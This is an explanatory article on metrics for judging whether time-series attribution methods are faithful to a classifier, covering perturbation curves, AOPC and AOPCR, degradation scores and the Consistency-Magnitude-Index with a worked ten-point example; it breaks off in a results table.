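# Ranking metrics for the faithfulness of time-series attributions: area over the perturbation curve and normalised discounted cumulative gain

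## Time-series attributions and what makes one faithful

A time-series classifier assigns a class to a sequence of measurements over time, such as a heartbeat trace or the electricity use of a household appliance. An attribution explains one of its predictions by scoring how much each time point (a position in the series and its value) influenced the classifier's output for a given class. A clinician might use these scores to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant parts of a trace, and a developer might use them to find out why the classifier made an error.

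An attribution method may give high scores to parts of a time series that the model ignored. This error is hard to catch because evaluators usually have no ground truth to compare the scores with (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*), so they rely on indirect tests. Two of these tests use only an attribution's ranking of the time points. Area over the perturbation curve measures how far the model's output falls when the top-ranked points are removed. Normalised discounted cumulative gain checks whether the top-ranked points are the ones that a dataset marks as carrying the class.

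### What the classifier computes

The model's input is a list of N numbers, x1 to xN, one per time point. Its output is one number per class. In a public dataset of kitchen appliances, for example, the model takes a record of electricity use and scores three classes: washing machine, tumble dryer and dishwasher.

*Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) describes a layout that many deep networks for time-series classification share. A feature extractor, often a stack of convolutional layers, turns each time point into a vector (128 numbers long in the paper's models). The network averages these vectors over the whole series, and a final layer turns the average into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing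 it by the sum of the exponentials for all classes.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but logits have no fixed scale. With two classes, logits of 4 and 0 give the first class a probability of about 0.982. Logits of 14 and 10 give the same probability, since only the gap between them matters. If the gap doubles to 8, the probability rises only to 0.9997. A logit can therefore halve while the probability hardly changes, so an evaluator has to choose which of the two to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) allows either, provided that the evaluator tracks the same class when the input changes.

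### Signs and classes

Some attributions record only how important a time point was, while others also record whether it supported or opposed the model's prediction. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) sets out this difference for multiple-instance learning, in which a model receives a bag of items and learns from a single label for the whole bag. It defines a score for each item with respect to a chosen class. A positive score means that the item supports the class, a negative score means that it counts against the class, and the score's distance from zero is the item's importance.

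One of their experiments uses bags of handwritten digits. A bag belongs to class 1 if it contains an 8, to class 2 if it contains a 9, and to class 3 if it contains both. In a bag with both digits, the 8 supports class 3 and counts against class 2. Some networks scale each item by an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1. These weights mark the 8 and the 9 as important but cannot show that the 8 supports one class and counts against another, because they are never negative and are the same for every class.

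A time series can be treated in the same way, with the series as the bag and its time points as the items. Most datasets label whole series but not individual points, as multiple-instance learning assumes. Unlike in a classical bag, however, the order of the points matters. Signs are useful here too. On the kitchen-appliance data, the model that Early and colleagues trained associates spikes above a value of five with tumble dryers. One washing-machine series contains a few short spikes of that kind, and its attribution for "washing machine" gives them negative scores. An unsigned attribution could only have marked the spikes as important, and a reader might well have taken them as evidence of a washing machine.

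### A ten-point example

A very small model makes it possible to check by hand what an attribution should contain. Take a series of ten time points, with value 2 at points 4 to 7 and value 0 everywhere else:

0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0

The class is "contains a plateau", and the dataset labels points 4 to 7 as carrying it. The model's logit for the class is

(x4 − x3) + (x7 − x8) = (2 − 0) + (2 − 0) = 4.

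The first bracket measures the step up onto the plateau and the second measures the step down. Points 5 and 6 do not appear in the formula, so the logit depends only on the edges. A series with two isolated spikes at points 4 and 7 would also get a logit of 4.

Trained networks can highlight mainly the edges of a pattern. Early and colleagues built WebTraffic, a synthetic dataset with ten classes, and inserted a known pattern into every series in nine of them. For the Cutoff class, they replaced a stretch of each series with values close to zero. Their most accurate model mainly highlights the start and end of that stretch, although every point in it belongs to the pattern.

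### Where the scores come from

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes when one time point's value changes slightly. In the ten-point example, it is +1 at points 4 and 7, −1 at points 3 and 8, and 0 elsewhere. Some users keep the sign, while others take the absolute value, which makes all four edge points equally important.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the series with a reference series, often all zeros. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the real series. It then multiplies each point's average gradient by the difference between its real and reference values to get the point's score. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two series.

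SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If the real time points replace those of a reference series one by one, in random order, a point's score is the average change in the model's output when that point is added. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of points, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra point, so in practice users sample. Early and colleagues used 500 samples per explanation and still found SHAP more than 800 times slower than their own method.

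Class activation mapping uses the averaging step near the end of the network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) developed it for images in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, and it applies directly to time series. The last convolutional layer produces several activations at each position, and the final layer has one weight per activation for each class. A position's score for a class is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the corresponding weight for that class. Because averaging and weighting are both linear, the average of the scores over all positions equals the class's logit, apart from a constant term.

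Other models score every time point as part of making the prediction. Early and colleagues' MILLET classifiers keep the feature extractor and replace the averaging step. In the conjunctive pooling version, one part of the network gives each time point a score for every class, and another gives it an attention weight between 0 and 1. The logit for each class is the average, over all time points, of the score multiplied by the weight. These products are the attribution, so it needs no extra computation. A variant that uses attention alone gives scores that do not depend on the class.

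Such a model's scores produce its prediction, but this does not guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to test like any other, and they cite attention, which many had considered interpretable until later work cast doubt on it. Convolutional layers can also make scores unfaithful, including those from class activation mapping, because they mix each time point with its neighbours before scoring. A network could compute the whole difference (x4 − x3) at position 4, and its scores would then credit point 4 with the step and give point 3 nothing, even though a change at point 3 would alter the logit.

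The methods can also disagree even when none of them is wrong. For the ten-point model, integrated gradients and SHAP give identical scores because the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. But the scores depend on the reference. The table compares a reference of all zeros with one set to the series mean, 0.8, at every point.

| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
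| Value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, zero reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, mean reference | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows of scores add up to 4, which is the logit minus the reference's logit of 0. Against zeros, points 3 and 8 get no credit because they equal the reference. Against the mean, they get credit for being low where low values raise the logit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, find the same dependence on the reference in a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. A reference of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly, while a reference of (1, 0) gives all of it to the second input. They regard both answers as valid, since each compares the prediction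 with a different reference.

### Faithful, correctly placed, or merely convincing

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model actually used, regardless of what a person would have used. Jacovi and Goldberg require an explanation to reflect the model's true reasoning process. Shanklin and colleagues require it to accurately represent the model's behaviour for a particular input. Their definition is easier to work with because an evaluator can change the input and record the output without looking inside the network. Under either definition, a faithful attribution for the ten-point model must give high scores to points 4 and 7 and scores of zero to points 5 and 6. The table shows that points 3 and 8 are less clear-cut.

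An attribution can match a dataset's labels without being faithful to the model. Points 5 and 6 are part of the plateau, so a dataset is correct to label them. An attribution that gave equal scores to points 4, 5, 6 and 7 would match those labels perfectly but misdescribe the model. It would not warn its reader that the model could classify two isolated spikes as a plateau.

An attribution can also be judged by whether it convinces the person who looks at it, which the literature calls plausibility or persuasiveness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg show how much this can differ from faithfulness with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when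 it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the predictions with odd-looking highlights and would make better decisions, yet the highlights contain no information about which words the model used. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experimental evidence of a gap in models trained with a shortcut deliberately available in the data. More plausible explanations did not mean that a model relied less on the shortcut, and models that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible explanations.

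Jacovi and Goldberg group labels with plausibility, because labels from people reflect those people's ideas of what the model should do. That seems right for a doctor's markings on a heartbeat trace. It fits less well for WebTraffic, whose labels come from the program that generated the data rather than from anyone's opinion. Even there, though, a label records where the pattern is, and the model may recognise the class in some other way.

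Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it will always disagree with the model on some input. They call instead for measuring how faithful an explanation is, so that a method can count as faithful enough for a given use.

### From scores to orderings

Measuring how faithful an attribution is requires something to compare, and raw scores are hard to compare because their scales differ. In the table, the gradient at point 4 is 1, while the integrated gradients score is 2 or 1.2, depending on the reference. An attention weight cannot exceed 1. SHAP scores for a probability add up to a difference between two probabilities, whereas SHAP scores for a logit can add up to any number. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) cautions, about one of its own comparisons, that attributions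 on the log-odds scale, which for two classes is the difference between the logits, are not directly comparable in magnitude with attributions for probabilities.

Early and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by assuming only that a larger score means more support for the class. They sort the items from the highest score to the lowest and compare the resulting orders. For a time series, the items are time points, and the sorted list is an importance ordering. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) also ranks the positions of each input series by attributed importance, then compares the effect of that order with the effect of a random one.

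The orders differ considerably from method to method, so a metric can help choose between them. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical orders.

Sorting, however, discards the sizes of the scores and the gaps between them. The ordering stays the same if every score is multiplied by a hundred, or if the gap between first and second place shrinks to almost nothing. An ordering also does not mark zero, so it does not show where support for the class ends and evidence against it begins. In the ten-point model, points 3 and 8 come last if the user sorts signed gradients, but tie for first with points 4 and 7 if the user takes absolute values before sorting. An ordering has to put one tied point ahead of another, and the software's rule for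 doing so will look like a judgement about importance.

Whether these losses matter depends on how one interprets an attribution. Shanklin and colleagues observe that the same scores can be read as predicting how much the output will change, as ranking the inputs, or as picking out a top group of them. Some criteria, such as explanation infidelity, test the first reading directly by comparing the change the scores predict with the change that occurs when the input is altered. A ranking metric cannot detect a mismatch between the two if the scores put the inputs in the right order. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that, among infidelity and two other established criteria, any two can favour opposite explanations of the same prediction, so the choice of criterion is not neutral.

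We will compare the ranking metrics using two orderings of the ten-point series. Ordering A starts 4, 7, 1, 2, 3. It comes from sorting the zero-reference scores in the table and breaking ties by position. Points 4 and 7 are the ones that raise the logit, and points 1, 2 and 3 follow only because they are the earliest of the eight points that score zero. Ordering B starts 5, 6, 4, 7, 1. It could come from a method that scores the middle of the plateau highest and the edges lower. It places all four labelled points before any unlabelled one, but the model never uses points 5 and 6.

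## How a perturbation curve is built

Orderings A and B rank different points of the plateau as most important. An evaluator can test each ordering by removing points from the series in that order and rerunning the model after every removal. If the top-ranked points are the ones the model uses, its output for the class should fall early. The perturbation curve plots that output against the number of points removed.

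### The removal procedure

For one series and one attribution, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the unaltered series and record its output for the chosen class.
2. Sort the time points from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
3. Remove the first point, or the first block of points, by overwriting it with a fill value such as zero.
4. Run the model on the altered series and record its output for the same class.
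5. Remove the next point or block, leave the earlier ones overwritten, and run the model again.
6. Stop once a set share of the points is gone.

"Removing" a point means overwriting it with a fill value, because deleting it would shorten the series and shift every later point. The fill value can itself change the result; the ten-point example uses zero.

| Points removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
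|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, ordering A (4, 7, 1, 2, 3) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit, ordering B (5, 6, 4, 7, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Under ordering A, the first two removals remove both steps in the model's formula, so the logit falls to zero. Under ordering B, the first two removals leave the logit unchanged because points 5 and 6 do not appear in the formula. The logit starts to fall at the third removal.

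### From image patches to time series

The procedure comes from image classification, where earlier work had flipped single pixels in black-and-white images. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended this to any set of image regions and any way of overwriting them. The experiments replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant square and stopping after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. The process was repeated ten times to even out the randomness. Running two configurations, each with 5,040 images, took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

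Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time, identified the relevant regions better than the other two attribution methods on all three datasets. On one dataset, gradient-based attributions did worse than a random order.

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, brought a simpler form of the idea to time series. In a single step, they overwrote every point whose score exceeded a threshold, such as the 90th percentile, and measured how much accuracy the model lost. As a control, they overwrote the same number of random points. They tested five attribution methods on ten datasets. For a small convolutional network with zero as the fill value, the normalised change in accuracy was 0.48 for the best method, DeepLIFT, and 0.17 for random points. LIME, which explains a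 prediction by fitting a linear model to the outputs for similar inputs, scored 0.16, no better than random.

A single removal takes little compute but gives only one point on the curve. Removing the top four points of the ten-point series at once would give a logit of 0 under both A and B, so the orderings would look equally good. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) add in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* that a single removal can miss fluctuations in the output that may indicate a wrong ranking or an unsuitable fill value.

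### Block size, stopping point and cost

Each additional point on the curve requires another run of the model. A WebTraffic series has 1,008 time points, so removing them one at a time until a single point is left takes 1,007 runs, plus one for the unaltered series. To save time, Early and colleagues remove blocks of 5% of the series, about 50 points each, and stop once half the series is gone, which takes 10 runs.

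Early and colleagues also build curves for three random orderings as a baseline, which brings the total per series to 4,028 runs for the full procedure and 40 for the shortened one. For the 500 series in the WebTraffic test set, the totals are about two million and 20,000 runs. Early and colleagues measured about 8 milliseconds per run on a dataset with shorter series (463 points). At that speed, the full procedure would take about four and a half hours and the shortened one less than three minutes, though running many altered series in one batch would reduce both times.

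Perturbing points in blocks ignores their order within each block. If the first 50 points are perturbed together, the curve is the same however the attribution ranks them among themselves. Šimić and colleagues recommend a block size of 2–5% of the series length.

Where to stop depends on which part of the ranking the evaluator cares about. Samek and colleagues stopped early because they were interested in the highly relevant regions and considered the order among irrelevant ones unimportant. An evaluator who agrees could remove 1% at a time up to 10%, which takes the same ten runs as the 5% blocks but uses them all to test the top tenth of the ranking.

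Another option is to keep overwriting points until the predicted class changes, and count the points overwritten. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, lower the threshold from the 99th percentile of the attribution scores to the 25th, one percentile at a time, and note when the class changes. Fewer overwritten points indicate a better attribution. But some series never change class. Baer and colleagues point to an evaluation of 16 ways of overwriting points in which, for most datasets, at most 60% of the series changed class.

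### Which output to record

The shape of the curve also depends on whether it tracks a logit, a probability or accuracy. Suppose the ten-point model has one other class, whose logit is always 0. The logits 4, 2 and 0 under ordering A become probabilities of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. Both removals lower the logit by 2, but the first lowers the probability by only 0.10 and the second by 0.38. So on a curve of probabilities, a point can seem unimportant merely because the model was very confident when the point was removed. Removing a point can also lower the probability without changing the class's own logit, by raising the logit of another class.

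Logits avoid both problems but have no fixed scale. In *SEA-Net*, which presents a small classifier that builds on MILLET, Rehman and Mondal (2026) trained the MILLET architecture with two recipes and measured the average drop in the logit relative to random orderings. The drop was 2.46 with their own recipe and 12.06 with MILLET's longer one. They attribute the difference to confidence. A model trained for longer produces larger logits, so each removal lowers the logit more, whether or not the ranking is any better. Logit curves can therefore compare attributions for one model, but they are a poor way to compare models.

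Accuracy is the coarsest of the three. It is defined only over a set of series, and it does not change when a removal halves the logit of the correct class, as long as that class still has the highest logit.

The evaluator must also choose which class's output to track. Samek and colleagues used the predicted class, which requires no labels. The true class gives the same curve when the model is right, but when the model is wrong, the two curves can move in opposite directions. If a few spikes lead a model to mistake a washing machine for a tumble dryer, removing them should lower the output for "tumble dryer" and may raise the output for "washing machine". The attribution has to be for the same class as the curve, or the test will penalise it for explaining a different output.

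### Removing the least relevant points first

A steep fall does not prove that the ordering is good. Neural networks can be sensitive to small input changes, so an ordering may score well by ranking highly the places where a change disrupts the network, even if the model used nothing there to recognise the class. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) discuss this weakness for images in *Restricting the Flow* and credit Ancona and co-workers (2017) with the remedy of also running the procedure in the opposite direction.

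The usual order is "most relevant first", or MoRF. In the reverse order, "least relevant first" or LeRF, the output should stay high for many steps if the attribution is good, because the points that matter are still in place. According to the catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, MoRF tests whether the highlighted points are necessary for the prediction, and LeRF tests whether they are sufficient.

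Šimić and colleagues give an example in which the LeRF curve changes the conclusion drawn from the MoRF curve. For the same series, model and attribution, they compared two ways of overwriting points. With one of them, the probability of the predicted class dropped to 0 after a single MoRF removal, which looks like an excellent result. But the LeRF curve fell almost as fast, because the overwriting had pushed the series so far from the training data that the prediction failed regardless of which points were overwritten.

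LeRF has a weakness of its own when evaluators retrain the model on the altered inputs, which some do to make those inputs less unfamiliar to it. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods (2022)* shows that the retrained model may learn to infer the class from the shape of the overwritten area. An attribution method could then get a perfect score by producing a different shape for each class, without identifying any important feature. The procedure described here does not retrain the model, so the model cannot learn these shapes.

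Many papers use the terms deletion and insertion instead. Both come from *RISE* (2018), which introduced them as metrics alongside an attribution method for images. Deletion is MoRF removal, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blank input and adds the most important points first, so a large area is good. For the ten-point series, insertion into a row of zeros gives logits of 0, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 under ordering A and 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 under ordering B.

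DFKI notes that insertion is equivalent to deletion in the opposite order. Adding the top three of ten points produces the same series as removing the bottom seven, if the fill value is the same. The equivalence holds only for complete curves. If both procedures stop halfway, insertion has covered the series with few original points and LeRF deletion has covered those with most of them, so the results may differ.

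MoRF deletion and insertion can also favour different attributions. *TimeREISE* (2022) applied both to time series, using accuracy as the output and starting insertion from a series of mean values. The paper's method did best on deletion, whereas the noisy, spiky attributions of gradient-based methods were better suited to insertion.

### The degradation score

Schulz and colleagues combined the two curves into one number, the area between them. Baer and colleagues define this degradation score for time series as

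DS = (1/m) × [(LeRF₁ − MoRF₁) + (LeRF₂ − MoRF₂) + … + (LeRFₘ − MoRFₘ)],

where m is the number of removal steps, and LeRFᵢ and MoRFᵢ are the probabilities of the class after i steps in each order. It is the average gap between the curves and lies between −1 and 1. A positive score means that removing the top-ranked points does more damage than removing the bottom-ranked ones. At zero, the order makes no difference on average. A negative score means that the attribution tends to rank the points backwards.

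Schulz and colleagues first rescale the probabilities so that 1 is the model's average output on intact images and 0 is its output on fully overwritten ones. In one of their tests on a standard image classifier, random attributions scored 0.000, plain gradients 0.002 and integrated gradients 0.401.

The ten-point model outputs a logit, but dividing it by its starting value of 4 puts it on a similar scale. Suppose both orderings list their remaining points by position. The five lowest-ranked points are then 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5 under ordering A and 10, 9, 8, 3 and 2 under B. Overwriting either set with zeros leaves the logit at 4, so both LeRF curves stay at 1. The gaps are 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1 for A, which gives a degradation score of 0.9, and 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for B, which gives 0.5.

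If the evaluator continues until all ten points are replaced, the scores fall to 0.8 and 0.4. The MoRF and LeRF curves meet at the end because the whole series then consists of fill values, and the shrinking gap between them lowers the average. Degradation scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the stopping points match.

### The Consistency-Magnitude-Index

Šimić and colleagues object that the degradation score ignores where the gap between the curves occurs. A gap at the start shows that the attribution has put the most and least important points at the right ends of its ranking, so they count early gaps more. Their Decaying Degradation Score multiplies the gap at each position on the curve by

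((n − i + 1) / n)³,

where n is the number of positions and i = 1 is the unaltered series. They add up the results and divide by the largest possible total.

For the ten-point series, n is 6, and the weights of the five removals are in the ratio 125 : 64 : 27 : 8 : 1. Ordering A scores 0.72 and ordering B scores 0.10. B's plain degradation score was more than half of A's, because that metric weights the gap that opens at B's third removal the same as a gap at the first.

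An average over many series can also hide that an attribution works well for some and fails for others. The Perturbation Effect Size measures this as the share of series with a positive Decaying Degradation Score minus the share with a negative one. If 80 of 100 series have positive scores and 20 have negative ones, the effect size is 0.6.

The Consistency-Magnitude-Index (CMI) is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

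CMI = 2 / (1/|DDS| + 1/|PES|).

Here DDS is the mean Decaying Degradation Score over the dataset and PES is the Perturbation Effect Size. If they have opposite signs, the index is set to 0; otherwise it lies between 0 and 1. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller value, so an attribution scores high only if the gap between the curves is both wide and consistent. With a DDS of 0.3 and a PES of 0.6, the index is 0.4. With a DDS of 0.05 and a PES of 0.9, it is less than 0.1. The second case can occur when overwriting barely alters the series and the curves differ only slightly, but almost always in the right direction.

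Because the formula uses absolute values, an attribution that reliably ranks the points backwards scores as high on the index as one that ranks them correctly. Šimić and colleagues accept this because a user who notices the reversal can flip the ranking. But users can't detect the reversal from the index alone, so anyone who uses it to choose a method should also check the signs of the two components.

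Šimić and colleagues also recommend repeating the evaluation with several ways of overwriting points. Each way produces a ranking of the attribution methods, and they average these rankings, weighting each by the square of the highest index that any method achieved in it. In their worked example, the highest index is 0.049 with random noise and 0.451 with the mean of the series, so the ranking from the mean gets more than 80 times the weight and practically decides the result. Averaging in this way protects against a bad choice of fill value but requires more runs. With the 23 ways of overwriting in their study, two orders and ten steps per curve, evaluating one attribution of one series would take 460 runs.

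### Forecasts instead of classes

A forecasting model predicts future values and has no class output that could fall, so the evaluator overwrites past values, known as lags, and measures how much the forecast changes. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) proposed such a metric in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* and tried it on shop sales and household electricity use. *WinTSR* (2024) defines it as the average difference between the original and altered forecasts, over all outputs, future time steps and removal steps. The metric is called "area over the perturbation curve for regression" (AOPCR). In work on classification, AOPCR is a different metric, and the R refers to random orderings.

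NVIDIA's *NVExplain* framework (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) applies the procedure to a model that reads 512 past values and forecasts the next 72. For each future step, it ranks the latest 128 lags by attribution, replaces the top-ranked lags with the dataset's mean and records the absolute change in the forecast. A step passes if the change is large relative to the forecast and exceeds, by a set margin, the change from replacing random or bottom-ranked lags. On weather data, 96% of the steps passed with NVExplain's own attribution method, 54% with attention weights, 49% with integrated gradients and 7% with random scores.

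They also remove lags progressively and report the effect of removing the top-ranked lags minus the effect of removing the bottom-ranked ones, much like a degradation score. On one industrial dataset, removing the lags that attention ranked highest changed the forecast by 0.229 on their cumulative measure, about twice the 0.115 for random scores. Removing the lags that attention ranked lowest changed the forecast even more, giving a difference of −0.087, so the comparison with random scores would have been misleading on its own.

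## Area over the perturbation curve, compared with random orderings

A perturbation curve has one value for every removal step, so an evaluator who wants to compare attributions over hundreds of series has to reduce each curve to a single number. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in the model's output over the removal steps, most relevant points first:

AOPC = (1/L) × [(F₀ − F₁) + (F₀ − F₂) + … + (F₀ − F_L)],

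where L is the number of steps, F₀ is the output for the unaltered series, and Fₖ is the output after k steps. Every drop is relative to F₀ rather than to the previous step. A fall at the first step therefore counts again at all the later ones, and an ordering scores well by putting the important points early.

In the ten-point example, with five removals and zero as the fill value, the drops under ordering A are 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4, so the AOPC is 3.6. Under ordering B, the drops are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, so the AOPC is 2.0.

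Removing points in a random order also lowers the output. Each random removal has a one-in-ten chance of hitting point 4 and the same chance of hitting point 7, and either hit lowers the logit by 2. The expected drop therefore grows by 0.4 per removal, and its average over five removals is 1.2. AOPCR subtracts this baseline:

AOPCR = AOPC of the attribution's ordering − average AOPC of several random orderings.

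Ordering A gets 2.4 and ordering B gets 0.8.

For one series and one model, subtracting the random baseline cannot change which attribution scores highest, because it takes the same amount off every score. Shanklin and colleagues treat two criteria as equivalent when, as here, one is a shifted and positively rescaled version of the other and the shift and scale do not depend on the explanation. The baseline gives the score a meaningful zero and shows how much of it comes from the model's sensitivity to any alteration at all. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports the AOPC of random orderings separately for five models of patient data. It ranges from 0.002 to 0.007 with one way of perturbing the inputs, and from 0.004 to 0.012 with another. On the model with the 0.007 baseline, the paper's own method scores 0.016, so a random order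 scores almost half as much.

### Zero and negative scores

An AOPCR of zero means the ordering does no better than chance, whereas an AOPC of zero means the output did not change on average, which is usually worse than chance. For example, an ordering of the ten-point series that leaves points 4 and 7 until after the fifth removal has an AOPC of 0 and an AOPCR of −1.2.

Scores near zero are common for attributions that do not distinguish between classes. In experiments by Early and colleagues (2022) on bags of image segments, attention weights scored 0.005, while the best class-specific method scored 0.316 on the same model. The evaluation covered more than one class per bag, and a single ordering cannot be right for classes that depend on different items.

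Strongly negative scores are harder to explain. On WebTraffic, SHAP scored between −4.0 and −6.0 for the four MILLET versions of InceptionTime, a convolutional network. Early and colleagues interpret negative scores as worse than random and attribute them to the huge number of subsets that SHAP would have to sample for 1,008 time points. Too few samples would make SHAP's attributions noisy, but purely random attributions should give an AOPCR near zero. A score of −5 requires an ordering that systematically puts the wrong points first, which sampling noise alone does not explain.

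Two features of the set-up can give reasonable attributions low or negative scores. The first is sorting points by absolute value. A point that counts strongly against the class then ranks near the top, and removing it tends to raise the output. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) notes that one common perturbation score for time series ranks points this way, while another discards all points with scores of zero or below. The second is using a single logit for two classes, positive for one and negative for the other. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) points out, for a model of brain recordings, that the standard formula then gives a negative area when the output is negative. A good ordering moves a negative logit up towards zero, so the evaluator has to flip the sign.

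### Three procedures under nearly the same name

Three papers that build on one another call this metric AOPC-R or AOPCR, but each computes something different. The last two rows of the table show the results of each procedure on the ten-point example.

| | Early and colleagues (2022) | MILLET | SEA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed per step | one item | 5% of the series | 1% of the series |
| Stops when | one item is left | 50% is gone | 10% is gone |
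| Replacement | none, the bag shrinks | none in the formula | mean of the series |
| Random orderings subtracted | 10 | 3 | none in the formula |
| Ordering A | 1.78 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Ordering B | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the first two columns, removed points are set to zero because the ten-point model needs all ten inputs, and the values for random orderings are expected values. In a series this short, the smallest block is one point, and SEA-Net's procedure stops after one removal.

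The 2022 procedure suited its data. Bags of about 30 items need about 30 runs per curve, and items can be left out because a multiple-instance model accepts a bag of any size. But the authors found that the metric took too much computation for bags averaging 264 items. They mentioned stopping early to save time but did not try it.

Rehman and Mondal give two conflicting definitions of the AOPCR they use to evaluate SEA-Net. Their formula averages the drop in the logit without subtracting the result for random orderings, so it is an AOPC despite the name. But in the caption of a figure comparing SEA-Net with MILLET, they describe the AOPCR as the area between the model's own curve and a random one. A score of zero means chance performance only under the second definition. Their formula also counts the unaltered series as a step with a drop of zero, which multiplies every score by 10/11 when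 there are ten removals.

The stopping point affects more than the size of the score. The next table gives the AOPCR of both orderings for different numbers of removals, again with zero as the fill value.

| Removals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering A | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.53 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.78 |
| Ordering B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.13 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

Ordering B scores worse than chance if the evaluator stops after three removals and better than chance after four. Both results are correct, because B's first two points have no effect on the model's output, but B still places points 4 and 7 earlier than a random ordering would on average. A short curve measures only the top of the ranking, while a longer one also gives credit for getting the rest roughly right.

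On very long curves, the scores of good and mediocre orderings converge, because every step after the important points are gone shows the same large drop. A's lead over B shrinks from 1.6 over five removals to 0.89 over nine. In a series of 1,008 points where only 50 matter, most steps of a full curve would show this same drop, which is a good reason for MILLET and SEA-Net to stop early.

### Noise from the random orderings

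The expected AOPC of a random ordering in the ten-point example is 1.2, but a single random ordering can score from 0 to 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.96. Averaging three orderings reduces the standard deviation to 0.56, and averaging ten reduces it to 0.30. With three orderings, B would get a negative AOPCR by chance in about one in 15 evaluations. With ten, this would happen less than once in 100.

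*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* shows the same spread in real brain recordings, whose channels were removed in a different random order for each sample. The average AOPC over 596 test samples was 0.052, and the standard deviation was 0.271, more than five times the average, so the score for a single recording is not very informative.

Averaging over a test set removes most of this noise. If all 500 WebTraffic test series behaved like the ten-point example, the error in the mean AOPCR from using three orderings would be 0.025. The error would be 0.12 for a test set of 20 series, the smallest among the 85 public datasets on which Early and colleagues tested MILLET. Evaluators can also reuse the same random orderings for every attribution they compare on a model, so that the baseline cancels out of the differences between scores.

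The difference between the LeRF and MoRF curves, the basis of the degradation score, can be used without random orderings because its expected value for a random ordering is zero. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this difference for language models, removing up to 20% of the input, and computes it for pairs of random orderings as a check. The difference needs two curves per series, while MILLET's procedure needs four. In the ten-point example, it is 3.6 for A and 2.0 for B.

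### The scale of the logits

None of these baselines gives the score a fixed unit. Suppose a second version of the ten-point model multiplies the logit by 3. It detects plateaus in the same way, and ordering B still starts with two points that do not affect the model's output. But every drop is three times as large, so B's AOPCR rises from 0.8 to 2.4, the same score that the much better ordering A got on the original model.

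Rehman and Mondal trained the MILLET architecture with two recipes that changed its AOPCR in much the same way. They attribute the change to larger logits. The table gives their results on WebTraffic, including normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG@n), the metric that uses labelled time points.

| | Their recipe | MILLET's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum epochs (passes through the training data) | 400 | 1,500 |
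| Runs | 4 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 0.888 ± 0.007 | 0.918 ± 0.002 |
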